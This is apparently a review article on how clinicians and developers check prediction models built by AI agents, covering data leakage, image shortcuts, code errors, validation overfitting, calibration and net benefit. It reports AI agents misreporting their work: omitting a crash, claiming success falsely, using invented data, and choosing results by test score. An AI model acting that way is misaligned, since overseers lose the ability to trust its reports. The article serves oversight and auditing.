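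The program checks where a variable comes from and ignores its name. When the researchers gave the leaking variables harmless names, such as "severity index" for length of stay, the program still found the leak in all ten runs. A filter that searched for suspicious names had found it in all ten runs with the original names, but found it in none after the change.

The human task is to make and verify the labels. Any mistake in this work carries over into the model. When Bao and colleagues deliberately made their check miss some leaking variables, leakage remained only where the check had missed it. When they made it reject sound variables, the model lost useful information.

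LeakBench labels a diagnosis in the Chinese records as available at admission if the hospital marked it as present on admission. Ramadan and colleagues warn against relying on this mark. Under United States rules, staff assign it after they have coded the diagnoses, and it can include conditions that nobody knew about at admission. For example, a tumour that doctors discover on the third day can be marked as present on admission if the patient arrived with it. If the Chinese hospitals assign the mark in a similar way, some of the variables that LeakBench treats as sound would also leak information from after admission.

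Laboratory results have a related problem, because hours can pass between drawing a blood sample and the result appearing in the record. The result of a sample drawn in the 23rd hour may therefore arrive too late for a prediction at 24 hours. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the record system stored the value, because other timestamps may describe when something happened rather than when staff could see it.

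Free text is even harder to check. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that doctors often mention discharge plans in their daily notes before the patient leaves. Developers usually remove late notes and obvious words about discharge, but indirect hints can remain. Although a correct timestamp shows that a note existed at the prediction time, a clinician has to read some of the notes to judge whether their contents give away the outcome.

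One person is unlikely to know all of this. The extraction engineer knows when the database stores each kind of value and whether anyone can change it later. The clinician knows when staff learn that information in practice and what it implies about the patient. Together they can label variables in groups, such as all laboratory results or all procedure codes, instead of field by field.

Recording when each group of variables becomes known, for example "after discharge" or "when the system stores the result", would be more useful than recording a yes or no. Software could then work out which variables are available at any prediction time, and the hospital could reuse the list in its next project. Ramadan and colleagues propose that published articles include a similar short statement, naming the source and the timing assumptions for each class of variable.

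A clinician who did not make the labels can check them by looking at a few patients' records as they stood at the prediction time. Ramadan and colleagues suggest building patient timelines from the storage times for this purpose. If the model's input contains a value missing from the timeline, the label is wrong. This method works only if the hospital keeps the history of its records. MIMIC-IV holds the final diagnosis codes without a log of earlier versions, so nobody can tell from it which codes were visible on the second day.

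LeakBench's creators wrote its availability labels and rules themselves, and independent experts have not yet confirmed them, though a study is under way. When the researchers had a small language model judge 22 submissions, its verdicts on leakage agreed with theirs in 86% of cases, so a language model is not an obvious replacement for those experts.

The check also relies on what the agent declares. It rejects a derived variable with no stated origin, but accepts one if the agent falsely names only permitted sources. Software can reduce this risk by extracting the origins from the code that the agent ran. Even then, the check can miss leakage during data preparation, such as an average over the hours before and after the prediction time. It also does not test whether the outcome definition is right. A developer still has to read the code that prepares the variables.

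### Shortcuts in images

A model can also go wrong with data that were available in time if it relies on a shortcut, a feature that tracks the label without being a sign of the disease. Chest drains are a well-known example. Doctors insert them to treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so many radiographs labelled "pneumothorax" show one. A model that recognizes drains can score well on these images but is of little use for a patient whose pneumothorax nobody has noticed yet.

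The first version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues shows how to measure such a shortcut before training. In SIIM-ACR, a public set of chest radiographs, software detected a drain in 59.9% of the training images with a pneumothorax and in 10.2% of those without. Using the drain alone to predict pneumothorax gave an AUROC of 0.746 on the test images. A reviewer can ask for the same detection rates and AUROC for any suspected shortcut.

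In the current version, the agent trained a pneumothorax model on a different, larger dataset, NIH ChestX-ray14, with 86,524 images for development and 25,596 for testing. In the request, the clinician had warned about chest drains. The dataset does not include drain labels, so the researchers labelled the images with the agent's drain detector, which was trained on a subset with drain annotations. On its own test images, the detector found every drain and classified 97.1% of the images correctly.

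Zhao and colleagues then measured how far the predicted risk of pneumothorax still followed the presence of a drain. An ordinary correlation would not answer this. Patients with a pneumothorax have more drains and should also get higher predicted risks, so even a perfect model would show a correlation between the two. Partial correlation removes the part that the true diagnosis explains. When the diagnosis is simply yes or no, the calculation is:

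```
risk difference  = patient's predicted risk
                   − average predicted risk of patients with the same diagnosis

drain difference = patient's drain probability
                   − average drain probability of patients with the same diagnosis

partial correlation = correlation of the two differences, over all patients
```

Suppose patients without a pneumothorax have an average predicted risk of 0.20, and one of them, who has a drain, has a predicted risk of 0.55. This patient's risk difference is 0.35. If patients with drains generally have a higher predicted risk than the average for their diagnosis, the partial correlation is positive. The pneumothorax itself can't explain this pattern, because the calculation compares patients only with others who have the same diagnosis. A value of 1 would mean that the two differences rise in exact proportion, and a value near 0 means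 that little or no linear relationship is left.

The measures against the shortcut reduced the partial correlation between drains and predicted risk from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of the remaining variation in predicted risk that drains account for (the square of this correlation) therefore fell from 28% to about 0.5%. The share of false positives that were patients with a drain fell from 40% to 19%. It would be about 16% if drains had no influence on the errors.

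A reviewer should ask for the number of false positives as well as the share that occurred in patients with drains. Suppose the first model raised 100 false alarms, 40 of them in patients with drains. If a second model raised the same 40 and another 170 in patients without drains, the share would fall from 40% to 19%, even though patients with drains had as many false alarms as before. The low partial correlation makes this an unlikely explanation of the result, but the reviewer could use the counts to confirm it or rule it out.

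The researchers also tested the model on five external collections, including 6,490 images from Aachen, 1,196 from Nagoya and 181,739 from CheXpert, a public American dataset. These tests are useful because hospitals may differ in how they use drains. But the same software labelled the drains in all of these images, and nobody checked its labels by hand. If the software misses a type of drain that is common in Nagoya, the analysis would count those patients as having no drain and could underestimate how much the model relies on drains. A radiologist could check a few hundred labels from each hospital.

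The first version of the paper, in which the model was trained on SIIM-ACR, reported a smaller reduction in partial correlation, from 0.48 to 0.26. Because the two versions used different data, their results don't show that the agent got better at the task. According to the first version, the agent balanced the training images so that all four combinations of pneumothorax and drain carried similar weight. It also trained the model to discard information that a second network could use to tell whether there was a drain. This second step had little effect when it was weak and made training unstable when it was too strong.

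These methods can conflict with the agent's rule for keeping changes. If drains and pneumothorax occur together in the validation set, a model that relies on drains gets a higher AUROC. Removing the shortcut may lower the AUROC, and the loop would then discard the improvement. The specification should therefore set a separate limit on how much the model relies on the shortcut, such as a maximum partial correlation, which a change must meet before the agent compares AUROCs.

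### Shortcuts that nobody has named

The chest-drain result shows that an agent can reduce the effect of a shortcut after a clinician has pointed it out. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is not evidence that agents find shortcuts nobody has identified. They note that real shortcuts often come from differences between hospitals, the way staff take images or the habits of the people who label them. These are difficult to list in advance.

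Some predictive variables would not occur to any clinician. In one of the models that Ramadan and colleagues trained on diagnosis codes, a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important variable for predicting death or survival. They suspect that staff document such minor problems mainly when a patient is otherwise stable, which would make the code a sign of low risk. A reviewer could find this only by looking at what the model uses. Software can list the most influential variables, and the clinician can try to explain each one. If a variable has no medical explanation, the developer should retrain the model without it and see how much the score changes.

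For images, the equivalent check is to compare the regions that influenced a prediction with the regions that experts marked. This does not require reviewers to suspect a particular shortcut in advance, but it can miss a shortcut that lies inside the marked region or affects the whole image.

Clinicians can also look for traces of their own decisions. A chest drain is in the image because a doctor has already made the diagnosis, and hospital records contain many similar traces. Yang and colleagues give the example of an urgent lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis. The order may be in the record before the prediction time, so a leakage check will correctly allow it, but a model that relies on it is picking up a doctor's existing suspicion. Such signals can be highly predictive. In a study they cite of about 42.9 million hospitalizations, models that used only administrative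 data and the care team's activity performed almost as well as published models that used the full record.

A model that ranks patients already under investigation may reasonably use the lactate order, but a model meant to warn staff before they suspect anything may not have that information in time. Yang and colleagues cite results for an early version of the sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems. Its AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Without the predictions made after the first evidence that clinicians were planning treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Leaving out these predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the difference is not an exact measure of how much the model's performance depended on the clinicians.

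A later version of the same model held up much better under a similar test. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before the restriction and 0.80 to 0.90 after it, so a reviewer can't infer a model's result on this test from an earlier version or from its overall score. Software can run the test once the clinician decides which entries count as the first sign of suspicion. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the sign in advance and repeating the test with plausible alternatives, because a hospital may order some lactate tests as routine screening, when nobody suspects sepsis.

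## Checking the code and the analysis

Even when the specification and the data are sound, a developer has to check that the agent's code follows them, because some errors don't stop the code from running. A missing column stops the program with an error message, but the program runs normally when a filter drops the wrong patients or the model includes a variable that the plan excluded.

### An agent repeats a published eye study

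*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on an analysis with known results. The analysis came from an earlier study that followed 7,802 eyes at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London through up to 12 years of treatment for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels damage the central retina. The study's data and code are public.

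Wu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 27 separate sessions, nine each in Chat, Code and Cowork modes. Chat can't run scripts on its own, Code writes and runs them on the user's computer, and Cowork can also choose the programming language and the analytical strategy. In a third of the sessions, the agent only proposed research questions. In another third, it received three outcomes, wrote its own statistical plan and carried it out. In the rest, it carried out a detailed plan from the investigators. One of these last runs failed completely, leaving 17 analyses.

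At first sight the 17 analyses look reliable. All nine of the agent's own plans named suitable methods, and the median time for an eye to reach good vision (at least 70 letters on a standard chart) ranged only from 2.03 to 2.04 years across the analyses.

The errors were in the details of the code. All six Chat and Code runs with the agent's own plan analysed 5,794 eyes for this outcome instead of 5,978. Their code used a strict inequality (such as "greater than 0") where the reference code used a non-strict one (such as "at least 0"), so it left out cases exactly at the cutoff. One Cowork run also lost 184 eyes.

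A reviewer could not have found this error from the main results. The study used a Cox model, which estimates how much a patient characteristic multiplies the rate at which an event occurs. That multiplier is the hazard ratio. In the reference analysis it was 1.434 for every five letters, so an eye that could read five more letters at the start reached good vision at 1.434 times the rate. Five of the agent's analyses gave 1.075 instead, because they measured vision in single letters. Each extra letter multiplies the rate again, so the conversion is a fifth power:

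```
hazard ratio per letter        = 1.075
hazard ratio per five letters  = 1.075^5  ≈ 1.44
```

The result was therefore almost the same as the reference, although a clinician who assumed the usual five-letter unit would mistake a 44% higher rate for a 7.5% higher one. These five analyses also matched the reference's concordance of 0.749. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs in which the model correctly predicts who has the event first, and as with the AUROC, 0.5 is no better than guessing. All five analyses were missing the 184 eyes, which only the cohort count revealed.

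The investigators' plan largely solved this problem by stating the eligibility rules in full. It also told the agent, with reasons, to leave the number of injections out of the Cox model. One problem is that an eye that takes longer to reach good vision has more time to receive injections, so the count is partly a consequence of the outcome. All eight completed analyses included the count anyway. In four, the hazard ratio was 12 to 15% too low, and in the other four it hardly changed. A reviewer who compared only the hazard ratios with the reference would therefore have accepted half of the faulty formulas.

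Wu and colleagues are not fully consistent on this point, because a note to their results table describes the injection count as a required variable that the agent failed to treat as changing over time. Either way, the formula did not match the plan. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models follow a plan's positive instructions more reliably than its exclusions, so a developer should check the exclusions first.

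The most misleading analysis came from a Cowork run that used Python instead of R, the language of the reference code. The reference analysis handles values that change during treatment by splitting each eye's follow-up into intervals and giving each interval a row, for 35,949 rows in all. The agent's version had 83,088 rows and a concordance of 0.867. Splitting the same follow-up into smaller intervals adds no patients or events, so it should not make a model better at ranking patients. Wu and colleagues write that all completed runs with the investigators' plan reached the reference cohort size, but their table lists 5,809 eyes for this run.

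The same run reversed the effect of starting vision on a second outcome. According to its summary, eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. The agent called this paradoxical but didn't look for a mistake. A clinician would probably have questioned the result at once.

In another run, the agent wrote the most precise plan, but its script treated starting vision as a set of categories instead of a number and crashed. The agent fixed the script, ran it again and reported the new results without mentioning the crash. Fixing a crash is normal, but a reviewer has to know which script produced the reported numbers. The run with the least specific plan had the correct cohort, so in this small sample a precise plan did not predict correct code.

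The study covers one agent and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere. The reference analysis has weaknesses too. A Cox model assumes that each variable multiplies the rate by the same factor throughout follow-up, and several variables violated that assumption. None of the agent's original runs tested it. When Wu and colleagues asked for diagnostic checks, the agent ran them in 17 of 18 analyses, so the plan should list those checks.

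### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

Running the agent several times and accepting the most common answer can still give a hospital the wrong result, so it doesn't replace reading the code. In the eye study, a majority vote among the nine analyses that used the agent's own plan would have chosen the wrong cohort by seven to two. All six Chat and Code runs made the mistake, which would happen only 1.6% of the time if each run independently had a 50% chance of making it. But the runs used the same language model, which tends to make the same choice in each run when a plan leaves something open.

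Disagreement is more useful. Two Cowork runs found 5,978 eyes, and a developer who investigated the difference of 184 would have quickly found the faulty inequality. It therefore makes sense to count the cohort with a second program, ideally a short script written by the developer or a different language model, and to investigate every difference.

The agent's own report of success is weak evidence too. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), one agent claimed success on every task but had succeeded on only 57%. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examines 580 failed runs of a data-analysis agent that repeatedly verifies its own work. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent delivered a wrong result that looked normal and reported no failure.

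Agents are better at repairing programs that crash than programs that run but return a wrong number. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) asked agents to write code that recalculates published European figures. When a program failed and the agent received the error message, it reached the exact answer in 14 of 20 cases. Retrying without the message worked in 10 of 15 cases. A wrong number triggers no repair, and even under the best condition, 18 of the 87 answers from working programs (21%) were wrong.

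### The best of thirty runs

Even if the code is correct, the highest validation score is partly luck, and a developer can estimate how much. Suppose an agent builds thirty versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and compares them on 400 validation patients. The standard error, which measures how much a score varies by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. If chance affects each version independently, the best of the thirty will score about 84% on average, two standard errors above its true accuracy.

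| Equally good versions compared | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Apparent accuracy of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.3% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 84.1% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.0% |

The agent's log would also seem to show steady progress. Among thirty equally good versions tested in random order, about four would set a new high score, counting the first (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30 ≈ 4.0). An agent that keeps every change that raises the score would therefore keep about three useless changes.

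In practice the excess is usually smaller, because all versions are tested on the same validation patients. If those patients happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help one version beat another. If the scores of any two versions have a correlation of 0.75, the average excess of the best of thirty falls to about one standard error. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) acknowledges that repeated comparison can produce a large gap in principle, and examines what keeps the gap small in ordinary machine-learning research.

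Overfitting to the validation set can still be severe when the set is tiny. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict AI models' scores on a long test from their results on a short version. It tried 34 methods and could check them against only six models. Over the search, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, which the researchers had withheld, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. A reviewer could not have detected this from the validation scores alone.

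An untouched test set removes this luck from the reported score. Telling the agent to validate more carefully is not a proven substitute. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested stricter written guidelines, among other remedies, but the results were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Taking scoring away from the agent is a stronger arrangement. In *AIRA_2* (2026), separate software calculates all scores, and the data for choosing the final version are different from the data that guide the search. The agent sees neither the selection data nor the test data. A hospital with few patients may not have enough data for the extra split, but it can still run the scoring outside the agent's environment.

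The developer should also read what the evaluation code sends back to the agent. In the first experiment of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the report on failed cases included the expected answers. The researchers removed them before the second experiment.

### Logs and code as evidence

These problems are hard to find from a written summary. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that automate machine-learning research from the idea to the finished paper. It used an invented puzzle about strings of symbols, so that the answers could not have been in the systems' training data.

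In one experiment, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, which capped the expected accuracy of a sound method at 80% or 70%. They found no sign that either system, The AI Scientist v2 or Agent Laboratory, trained on the test data. However, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or invented its own in 5 of 20 runs, and Agent Laboratory did so in 2 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its five runs. The finished papers did not always disclose the change. A developer could have caught it by comparing the number of test cases supplied with the number scored.

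Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which result to report. They took sets of five finished experiments and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then selected this experiment in 49% of 200 trials, compared with none before the swap. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems were using the test scores to choose, so those scores were no longer an independent check.

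The AI Scientist v2 also ignored instructions about metrics. In 16 of 40 runs it reported neither of the two that the task specified.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to audit 200 projects for each of four faults: unsuitable choice of benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics and selection by test score. Half of the projects audited for each fault had it.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
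|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects flagged | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code helped most with data leakage, where the share of correct verdicts rose from 46% to 80%. The researchers had inserted some of the faults by editing the code and logs, and these may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally.

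Even the better auditor isn't accurate enough to make the final decision. If 10 of 100 projects were faulty, it would flag about 8 of those 10, along with 27 of the 90 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be right. Some warnings about code that passes its tests still deserve attention, since a sample of 20 such warnings in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) included real differences between the code and the written instructions.

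The form of the record also matters. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) reports that auditing agents found inserted errors more accurately in the system's structured record than in an ordinary coding agent's folder of logs, scripts and figures. But in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that links every claim to its sources, code and experiments, and still found unresolved mismatches at rates of 3.6 to 16.7%.

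### Automatic verification in AMID

*Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes AMID, an agent system for medical imaging that checks each version of a model before that version can influence the search. Worker agents build the models and a separate reviewer process decides which results count, so the workers can't certify their own results.

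```
worker submits code, predictions, score and logs
reviewer examines the frozen code and files, outside the worker's session:
    validation    agreed split, permitted data only, all parts complete
    metric        correct calculation, correct direction
    predictions   complete, valid format, no copy of an earlier submission
    record        score traceable to this code and these files
if every check passes:   the version may compete for selection
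otherwise:               the version serves only for diagnosis and repair
```

Applying these checks during the search has an advantage over one audit at the end. If a version scores well because it used the wrong split, the agents will build on it, and every later version may inherit the fault. AMID is meant to exclude such a version before the agents build on it.

Liu and colleagues tested AMID with GPT-5.5 on the 20 ReX-MLE tasks, with the same 24-hour limit. AMID produced valid results on all 20, beat the best of the three agent systems from the original benchmark on 19, and tied on one. For outlining strokes, its Dice score was 0.71, compared with 0.04 for the best earlier agent and 0.79 for people, although the human scores come from different test data. AMID also did better on three tasks where the researchers gave the older systems GPT-5.5, so the newer language model doesn't explain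 the whole improvement.

Nobody has yet measured how much the reviewer contributed. AMID also plans its methods differently and runs several agents at once, and Liu and colleagues did not test it without the verification. They don't report how often the reviewer accepts faulty work or rejects sound work.

One accepted result shows what such checks can miss. According to Liu and colleagues, a model meant to classify the arrangement of the arteries at the base of the brain from CT scans collapsed to a fixed assumption about the anatomy. Its accuracy was 0.33, against 0.73 for people, yet its predictions could still be complete, in the right format and correctly scored. A simple additional check would be to count the model's different predictions and compare its score with the score from always giving the most common answer.

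AMID's reviewer looks for patient-level leakage between data splits. A hospital would also need to check, as LeakBench does, whether staff would have known each variable's value at the time of prediction. Liu and colleagues state that good challenge scores do not establish that a model is clinically safe or well calibrated.

### What a developer should inspect

Software should check the code and analysis first, because a fixed program can detect most of these errors by counting or comparing. The developer then examines whatever the software flags, along with the few places where a wrong line can look normal.

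| Part of the work | What software can check first | What the developer should inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Patient filters | Patients left after each filter, and patients exactly at each limit | Every line with <, ≤, > or ≥, against the specification |
| Merging and splitting of records | Rows, patients and events before and after each step | The reason for any unexpected change in rows per patient |
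| Model inputs | Variables in the fitted model, against the permitted and excluded lists | The formula, the unit of each variable, and whether the code treats it as a number or a category |
| Data splits | Patients in more than one set; cases supplied against cases scored | Any line that samples, replaces or generates data |
| Evaluation | Whether the code has changed since the baseline; the score recalculated from saved predictions | The metric's definition, and what the code reports back to the agent |
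| Predictions | Missing, duplicate or constant values | A few cases traced from the original record to the prediction |
| Logs | Crashes, reruns and every access to the test files | What changed after each crash, and which script produced each reported number |
| Discarded runs | The number of versions tried, with all their scores | Whether the winner's lead is larger than chance would explain |

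The check on exact limits would have exposed the missing eyes in the eye study. For each inequality, software can run the filter in its strict and non-strict forms and print the difference. A developer who sees a difference of 184 eyes knows that the choice matters. The specification should define which form is right, and if it doesn't, the clinician has to decide.

Fixed programs are also better suited than language models to checking totals and denominators. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) uses a language model to interpret differently worded tables in clinical trial reports and programmed rules to check the numbers. So far its evaluation covers only synthetic data with inserted errors.

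The log of discarded runs has to include versions that crashed or that the agent abandoned, because the amount by which the winner's score is likely to overstate its performance depends on how many versions were tried. Software can test the winner's lead by repeatedly drawing random samples of the validation patients, with replacement, and scoring both the winner and the runner-up on each sample. If the runner-up often scores higher, the developer has little reason to prefer the winner on score alone and can choose the version with better calibration or simpler code. The developer must make this choice before the final test.

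Wu and colleagues warn that line-by-line review uses up much of the time the agent saves. A developer can reduce the work by reading the final version in full and, for earlier versions, only the changes the agent kept. For discarded versions, checking the scores and the reasons for any crashes is usually enough. But the developer needs to read the evaluation code and the data preparation in full, even if the agent never changed them after the baseline, because a mistake there affects all thirty runs.

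The best time for this review is after the last training run and before the final test. The Aachen prototype does not pause at that point, but a hospital could add a pause by keeping the test data outside the agent's environment until the developer has approved the code. During the pause, the developer can correct a wrong filter or formula and have the agent repeat the affected runs. The corrected model can still be tested on untouched data.

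## Checking the finished model and its instructions for use

Once the developer has approved the code, the agent can run the final test. The clinician then has to decide whether the model is good enough to try in the clinic. Besides the test score, this decision requires results from patients outside the development data, separate results for each hospital and patient group, a comparison of predicted risks with actual outcomes, and an estimate of whether acting on the alerts does more good than harm. The manual needs its own review because most users will learn about the model only from it.

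### Results from other hospitals and patient groups

The final test measures how well the model does on new patients from the same source as the training data. External validation uses patients from a hospital or period not used in development, and the results can be very different.

The pneumothorax models built by Zhao and colleagues, for example, performed worse on images from Nagoya than on VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest radiographs, when tested on images without a chest drain. Without the measures against the chest-drain shortcut, the AUROC on these images was 0.873 on VinDr-CXR and 0.701 on the Nagoya images. With the measures, it rose to 0.963 and 0.898. A hospital in Nagoya that relied on the VinDr-CXR results would have greatly overestimated the performance of the model built without the measures and somewhat overestimated that of the model built with them.

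Zhao and colleagues report results from other hospitals only for their two pneumothorax models. They tested the femoral-head model on 27 images, all from the same in-house collection as the training data. Its mean Dice was 0.928 overall and 0.906 on the cases the clinician had classed as difficult. A reviewer should ask for every model's results to be broken down in this way, by hospital, age, sex, severity and type of scanner. The clinician should choose the groups before seeing any results, because anyone who looks through enough groups afterwards will find one where the model does badly by chance.

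As with the test set, the developer should run the external validation outside the agent's environment and use different patients to validate any new version made in response to a poor result. A hospital without a partner can use its own patients from a later period. This would reveal problems caused by changes over time, but not those caused by differences between hospitals.

### Calibration

The simplest check of calibration compares totals. If a model's predicted risks add up to 100 cases and 80 patients fall ill, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 0.8, and the model overestimates risk on average. But the totals can match even when the individual risks are badly wrong, so a developer also estimates the calibration slope. This uses odds, which are the risk divided by one minus the risk:

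```
log(observed odds) = a + b × log(predicted odds)

b = calibration slope
a = 0 and b = 1:  predicted risks match observed frequencies
```

A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which often happens when a model has fitted its training patients too closely. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. Here is a model with a slope of 0.5 and a = 0:

| Predicted risk | Predicted odds | Observed odds | Observed frequency |
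|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/9 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 75% |

A model might predict a 10% risk for each of 100 patients and a 90% risk for each of another 100, when 25 of the first group and 75 of the second fall ill. The predicted and observed totals are both 100, but patients in the low-risk group fall ill two and a half times as often as predicted. A calibration plot, which shows observed frequency against predicted risk, would reveal this. It can also reveal errors that the calibration slope misses, such as when a model is accurate for most patients and wrong only at the highest risks.

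The AUROC can't replace these checks. For example, the ADNEX model estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would not change its AUROC (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

A developer can often repair poor calibration by estimating a and b on a separate group of patients and using them to correct the risks. This leaves the ranking of patients unchanged as long as the slope is positive, but it changes which patients lie above a given operating threshold, so the clinician has to review the missed cases and false alarms again.

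### Net benefit

Even a model with good ranking and calibration may not improve decisions. Van Calster and colleagues state that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. Net benefit addresses usefulness directly by subtracting the harm of false alarms from the benefit of the cases found:

```
NB = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP = patients with the condition whom the model flags
FP = patients without it whom the model flags
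n  = all patients
t  = risk above which an alert is worthwhile
```

The last factor converts false alarms into the same unit as found cases. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, t is 5% and t/(1 − t) is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one found case. Take the earlier example of 1,000 chest radiographs, of which 100 show a pneumothorax:

| Policy | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit at t = 5% |
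|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the model | 80 | 90 | 0.080 − 0.090/19 = 0.075 |
| Alert for everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.100 − 0.900/19 = 0.053 |
| Alert for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Following the model is worth as much as finding 75 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. The comparison with the other two policies matters more than this number. If a model does worse than alerting for every patient, the clinic is better off without it at that threshold, whatever its AUROC.

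Clinicians may disagree about t. For ADNEX, a threshold of 10% is common, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one performed on a woman with cancer. But when clinicians from several countries discussed it, their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A decision curve therefore plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, with the model's alerts adjusted to match each one. The model should have a higher net benefit than both simple policies across the range that the hospital's clinicians consider reasonable. They should agree on that range before they see the curve.

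Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 measures and recommend that every evaluation include the AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the condition. F1, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number, came out worst. An incorrect model can be expected to beat the correct one on F1, and it doesn't properly account for the consequences of false positives and false negatives. The sample specification in the Aachen instructions lists F1 but neither calibration nor net benefit, so a clinician who wants those has to ask for them.

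### How many patients a test needs

A result from a small test can be too uncertain to use. Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of 90% and wants to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The usual approximation gives the number of patients with the condition:

```
patients with the condition = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05²  ≈ 138
all patients, if 2% have it  = 138 / 0.02                  ≈ 6,900
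```

The hospital needs 138 patients with the condition from each site or patient group for which it wants the same precision. At 2% prevalence, four sites would need about 27,600 patients in total.

The hospital can save effort by selecting 138 patients with the condition and a few hundred without it. This is enough to estimate sensitivity and specificity if the selected patients are typical. But the share of sick patients would be artificially high, so the hospital could not measure precision, calibration or net benefit directly from this sample. If staff find the 138 patients through diagnosis codes, they may miss patients who have the condition but lack the code.

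The calculation depends on a guess about the result. If the true sensitivity is 60%, the same 138 patients give a margin of about 8 points instead of 5, and a 5-point margin would require about 369 patients. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Riley, 2025) proposes treating the expected performance as uncertain. The hospital can then choose a sample size that will probably give a precise enough estimate, even if the guess is somewhat wrong.

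The required number also depends on what the hospital wants to know. For the AUROC, *powerROC* (2025), a web tool for this calculation, recommends a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1. Riley's example is a model that predicts deterioration in patients with COVID-19. Judging whether more data would improve the decision to use that model required considerably fewer patients than measuring its calibration precisely. A hospital with few cases may therefore be able to decide whether a model is worth testing in the clinic before it can measure the model's calibration precisely.

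### The manual for the pneumothorax model

Zhao and colleagues print an excerpt from the guidance their agent wrote for the pneumothorax model. It recommends using the model to help radiologists and clinicians, for example to sort urgent cases in emergency and intensive care. According to the guidance, the default threshold "favors specificity" and gives about 60% sensitivity and 84% specificity. The next sentence is a fragment: "Because a missed pneumothorax is more harmful than a false positive."

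The fragment appears to be the reason for the threshold, but it supports the opposite choice, because a threshold should usually favour sensitivity if a miss is worse than a false alarm. Words may be missing here, since the excerpt has marked omissions elsewhere. As printed, it could lead a hurried reader to believe that the model was set up to avoid misses.

The numbers show what this means in practice. The guidance also gives figures for images without a chest drain, 68% sensitivity and 85% specificity. For 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a pneumothorax:

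| | All images | Images without a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax found | 30 | 34 |
| Pneumothorax missed | 20 | 16 |
| False alarms | 152 | about 143 |

With the figures for all images, the model misses two in five cases, and only about one alert in six is correct. The threshold may still be right, depending on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. By net benefit, the model does better than no alerts if a miss is more than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm (152/30), and better than an alert for everyone if a miss is less than about 40 times as bad (798/20). Between those limits the model is useful, but a lower threshold might be more useful still. The clinician should ask for the same three counts at several thresholds before choosing one. If there is a good reason to favour specificity, such as a ward that already has too many alarms, the manual should give it.

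The figures for patients without a drain are the relevant ones for the recommended uses, because the guidance excludes patients who already have a drain. Sensitivity among those excluded patients is 55%. For the overall sensitivity to be 60%, about six in ten of the test images with a pneumothorax must have shown a drain. The overall figure therefore includes many patients for whom the model isn't meant. Here it understates the model's performance on the intended patients, but for another model it could just as easily overstate it.

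The list of exclusions is the best part of the guidance. It warns against using the model on children, to measure the size of a pneumothorax, to make decisions about drainage, or in place of CT in small or complex cases. However, the guidance describes the model as "not validated" for patients with a drain, although the agent had measured its sensitivity in this group and found it low. A plain instruction not to rely on the model for these patients would be better. Since the agent also built a drain detector, software could enforce the exclusion by withholding the score whenever it detects a drain.

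A short script can also check the numbers in such a manual by recalculating the sensitivity and specificity from the saved predictions and comparing them with the text. A clinician has to check whether the advice follows from the numbers. The Aachen instructions don't require the manual to include confidence intervals, results by patient group or the reason for the threshold.

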